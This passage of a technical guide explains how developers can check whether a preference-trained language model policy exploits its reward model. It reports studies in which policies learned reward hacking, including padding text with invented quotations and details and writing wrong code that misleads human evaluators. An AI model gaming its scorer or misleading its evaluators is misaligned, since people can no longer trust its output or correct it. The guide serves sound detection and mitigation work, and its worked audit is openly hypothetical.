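| Proxy exploitation | Lead mostly stays | Lead shrinks if the policy exploits length or format | Lead shrinks or disappears | Experts choose the policy's text less often than the scorer predicts |

Scorer bias and proxy exploitation predict nearly the same results. As in the audit, results for the starting model can distinguish them, because only exploitation develops during training. Several explanations can be true at once, so it helps to record how many points of the policy's lead each test removes.

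### What each test can miss

A developer can find out how much of the policy's lead came from weak human writing by commissioning stronger references for about 100 of the prompts. If the new texts score 0.6 points higher than the old ones, weak references account for 0.6 points of the lead. This only works if the scorer gives better writing higher scores. Otherwise, an expert's text might score no higher than the old reference, and the developer would wrongly rule out weak references as a cause. Readers should therefore first check that the new references are better than the old ones, without knowing which are which.

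To match length and format, the developer can ask the policy for responses as long as the references, apply the same formatting rules to both, and score them again. Matching them this way can remove something readers value, such as a useful list. A format's effect on the score can also depend on the prompt. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, then ranked first on the reward model benchmark RewardBench 2, strongly favored lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts. A single correction for lists would be wrong for at least one of these groups, so developers should run this test separately for each kind of prompt.

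An independent scorer exposes exploitation well because a policy learns the quirks of the scorer that trained it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counseling chatbot against two reward models that shared about two thirds of their training data. The chatbot exploited mostly different patterns in each.

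A second scorer is less likely to expose a bias it shares with the first. Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the biases of four reward models to the comparisons used to train them, and Laurito and colleagues found that all five language models they tested favored GPT-4's product descriptions. A second scorer could therefore easily confirm a lead that readers would reject. It should at least be trained on different comparisons, made by different labellers. Even then, agreement between the two scorers is weaker evidence than disagreement.

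A poor second scorer can also miss a real difference. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had four language models rate stories by people and by GPT-2. Two of the four showed no clear preference, although teachers clearly preferred the human stories. A developer should first test the second scorer on pairs where the better text is already known.

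### Choosing the judges

The result of a blind comparison can depend on who votes. For the story experiment, Chiang and Lee hired three certified English teachers through a freelancing website. The teachers rated 200 stories by users of a Reddit writing forum and 200 that GPT-2 had written from the same prompts. On a five-point scale, the human stories averaged 3.78 for enjoyment and 4.29 for how well the sentences fit together, while GPT-2's averaged 2.59 and 3.19.

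Karpinska and colleagues found in 2021 that crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could not tell human stories from GPT-2's. A developer who relied on those crowdworkers might have concluded that GPT-2 wrote stories as well as people did.

The teachers rarely agreed about individual stories. All three gave the same enjoyment rating to only 9.5% of the human stories and 3.5% of GPT-2's. Their averages could still separate the two groups because each average combined 600 ratings. A panel like this can show whether a policy beats the human references overall, but finding the prompts on which it exploits the scorer requires more ratings per prompt.

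Low agreement can mean that readers have different tastes or that they aren't paying attention. In the fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, agreement on the quality of passages from the fine-tuned models was 0.67 among trained writers and 0.12 among general readers, where 0 is chance. Adding a few pairs in which one text is obviously damaged, such as by shuffling its sentences, would help distinguish the two explanations, because attentive readers should agree on those pairs whatever their taste.

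The developer should choose judges based on who will use the text. General readers can judge a thriller written for them, but judging a legal summary takes someone who would notice a misquoted statute. The developer should choose the judges before seeing any votes, to avoid picking whichever group gives the answer it prefers.

Judges should also explain their votes before they learn who wrote each passage. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 writers after telling them that they had preferred some machine-written passages, and some of the writers began to question the criteria they had used. The writers had already explained their votes in two to five sentences with quotations from the passages, so the disclosure couldn't affect those explanations. Such explanations can also give a developer the first hint of what a policy is exploiting.

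### Text that people cannot check

Blind votes are least reliable when a wrong answer looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes this problem worse, using two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, the policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could see the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take around 15 minutes to read. In the second task, the policy wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program and write their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

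For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple tests people tend to write. The evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether the starting model or the trained policy had written them.

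| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

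The trained policies were barely more accurate than the starting models, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. With the specialized reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The trained policies' wrong answers had fewer obvious faults. The starting model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, while the trained policy kept its argument consistent and supported it with invented quotations and statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while a program by the starting model that evaluators easily caught passed 58.3%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so less effort doesn't explain their errors.

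These evaluators didn't compare the outputs with human references. If they had, the trained policy's observed win rate would probably have risen along with its predicted one, even without any gain in accuracy, and the audit would have shown little or no shortfall.

Researchers dispute how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the experiment. During training, the program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which left too little information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but had no way to check it against the passage.

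Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking.

When the passages were cut again and hidden from the reward model, but the other changes were kept, accuracy stayed near chance and reward hacking still did not appear. The original result therefore seems to depend on the older model or the prompting as well as the missing text.

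*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics answer that Wen and colleagues' paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard.

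The critique weakens the evidence about how often this happens, but not the evidence that it can happen. Chandna and colleagues retested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In programming, the software also cut about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. Whoever is right, a developer should give the policy, the scorer and the judges all the material they need to recognize a correct answer.

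When ordinary readers can't check a text, a developer can use several substitutes:

- **Checkable parts.** A developer can't easily verify a whole research report but can check 20 of its claims against their sources. For programs, hidden tests do the same job. The programming problems came with 34 tests on average, while evaluators wrote about 2.4 per program. A policy could still exploit whatever the checks leave out.
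- **More time.** The accepted answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people without a time limit. A developer could give a small sample of responses this much attention and see whether the verdicts differ from those of hurried readers.
- **Expert panels.** Specialists notice errors that others miss, but they don't always agree. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly about language models' responses, even with a shared rubric.

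Mixing in answers the developer knows are wrong would show how often a panel approves a convincing error. Some should come from the trained policy, because its wrong answers are harder to catch than the starting model's. A detector that uses the model's internal state is not yet a good substitute. Wen and colleagues tried one that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own policy.

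### Finding the exploited feature

Votes can show that a policy exploits its scorer without showing how. The automated search by Wang and colleagues, published in February 2026, looks for the features that a reward model wrongly rewards:

1. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and suggests features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones.
2. Another model rewrites responses to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible.
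3. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses the better one.
4. The search keeps the features that raise the score but that Claude dislikes, and a language model suggests variations on them for the next round.

The search produced 17 candidates for Skywork-V2-8B, from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 held up on new prompts. One line of candidates began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the score. Two rounds later it reached extra spaces between words, which raised the score, and then triple spaces. Another candidate, an unsourced quotation from an official, led the researchers to test invented details in general. In answers about events that never happened, such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, equivalent to a 93% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. Claude chose the version with the invented details only 16% of the time.

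The search can't find a bias that Claude shares with the reward model, and a policy may never learn the biases that the search does find. To investigate a flagged policy, a developer could start the search from that policy's responses and the human references, then have people judge the final candidates.

The evolving penalties that Baldo and colleagues introduced in October 2026 look for exploitation while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores. If it sees the same suspicious pattern being rewarded on several prompts, it writes a penalty for it. A smaller model checks every new response against the current list, and

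training reward = r(response) − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A penalty leaves the list once no response triggers it. The researchers tested the method on counseling and short stories, with external benchmarks as the measure of quality:

| Training | Counseling, best checkpoint | Counseling, final | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
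| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Late in training, the policies without penalties had higher reward model scores but lower benchmark scores than the policies with penalties. About 60% of their counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost all of their stories contained the word "galactic". A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, but a comparison with human references could show whether the policies begin that way more often than real counselors do.

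Language models judged the counseling benchmark, and the main judge was the same model that wrote the penalties. Two other judges also ranked the policy with penalties higher, which makes it less likely that the result reflects one model's preferences. The method catches a pattern only after it has begun to spread, and checking every response adds to the cost of training.

Outlier detection, which Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, doesn't require anyone to name the pattern. Their reward model compresses each response into a list of numbers, and its training discourages it from keeping information that doesn't help predict preferences. The method measures how far a response lies from the starting model's responses:

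distance² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here, s is the list for the new response, μ is the starting model's average list, and Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together. If one number usually varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a shift of 1 counts as one standard deviation in the first and ten in the second. The method flags a response if less than 1% of the starting model's own responses would have a distance that large. The alarm is the share of responses it flags.

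Across four language models, responses that GPT-4 had labeled as reward hacking lay much farther out than normal ones. When policies were trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply, so a developer could use that rise to decide when to stop training. But the outliers have to be measured inside the special reward model, because those in an ordinary one were more scattered and did not reliably indicate reward hacking.

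Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check for excessive caution, irrelevance, and wordy or repetitive text, so their results provide little evidence about subtler exploitation. The method compares the policy's writing with the starting model's, so it might also flag unusually good writing as an outlier. Adding human references to the comparison could reduce these false alarms, but they did not test this.

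### One flagged policy

The invented policy from the audit can show how the tests work together. At its middle checkpoint, it led the human references by 1.5 points on average. The scorer predicted a 72% win rate, but readers chose the policy's text only 55% of the time. Suppose that the policy summarizes Reddit posts, and that the developer runs the tests one after another, keeping the stronger references and the matched length once they are in place:

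| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the starting model | Predicted win rate 42%, observed 41% | The scorer was not noticeably biased before training |
| Stronger references by paid writers | Average lead falls from 1.5 to 0.9 points | Weak references explain 0.6 points |
| Matched length | Average lead falls from 0.9 to 0.6 points | Length explains 0.3 points |
| Independent scorer | Predicts a 45% win rate, while the training scorer predicts 59% | The remaining lead is specific to the training scorer |
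| Blind expert comparison, 200 votes | Experts choose the policy's summaries 44% of the time | The remaining lead does not reflect better text |

The experts' 44% is 15 points, or more than four standard errors, below the training scorer's prediction. The starting model had almost no such gap, so the most likely cause is that the policy learned to exploit the scorer. An automated search then finds that 70% of the policy's summaries end with "What should I do?", compared with 10% of the paid writers'.

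To check this, the developer replaces the question with an equally long detail from the post. The edited summaries score 0.8 points lower on average, although readers prefer them to the originals 65% of the time. The question appears in 70% of summaries, so it adds about 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 points to the average lead, which is nearly all of the remaining 0.6.

The developer therefore returns to the early checkpoint, where the predicted and observed win rates were 58% and 57%. Before resuming policy training, the developer trains the scorer on pairs of summaries with and without the unnecessary question. Later audits use the paid writers' summaries instead of the old references, because the policy's original lead came partly from weak human writing.

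If the starting model had shown the same 15-point shortfall, the developer would have had to correct the scorer before judging any checkpoint. If experts had chosen the policy's summaries 59% of the time, the developer would have had no reason to go back.

### Acting on the result

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is the quickest remedy for exploitation, but it gives up any real progress made since, and even the best checkpoint may already have some of the fault. In the counseling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the policy trained without penalties scored 3.29 for natural, unrepetitive replies at its best checkpoint, then fell to 2.52 late in training. The policy trained with penalties scored 3.66 at that late stage. Returning to the best checkpoint recovered much of the loss, but penalizing the exploitative patterns let training continue usefully.

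Retraining the reward model on an exploited pattern can remove that pattern without making the model safe. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs targeting the exploits they had found to the reward model's original 30,000. Its test accuracy hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy trained against it still improved at first and then declined, mostly through patterns the earlier policy had not used. A retrained reward model therefore needs a new fairness test, new scores for the human references and another audit of the policy.

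Retraining the whole scorer at every step would take too much compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead updates only a small part of it, which also receives the policy's internal representation of each response. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval by 5.2 to 8.0 points. However, the updates treat the response that the scorer already rates highest as the better one, so without new human votes they can't correct the scorer when it strongly rewards a bad pattern.

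If the policy's lead mostly disappears when it is compared with stronger writers, and experts find nothing wrong with its text, the right response is to use better references. The policy can stay as it is if the references are only used to flag suspiciously high scores. If they also set a target or limit for the reward, the old references may have kept the policy from doing as well as it could, and it may be worth training again with the new ones.

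The developer can accept the improvement if the policy still outscores the human text when the references are stronger and the lengths are matched, a second scorer agrees, and suitable judges choose the policy's text about as often as predicted. For work that those judges can't check, the developer should also have evidence from hidden tests, source checks or experts with enough time. The developer then needs to raise any reward limit based on the old human score, or further training will gain little from text that readers prefer.
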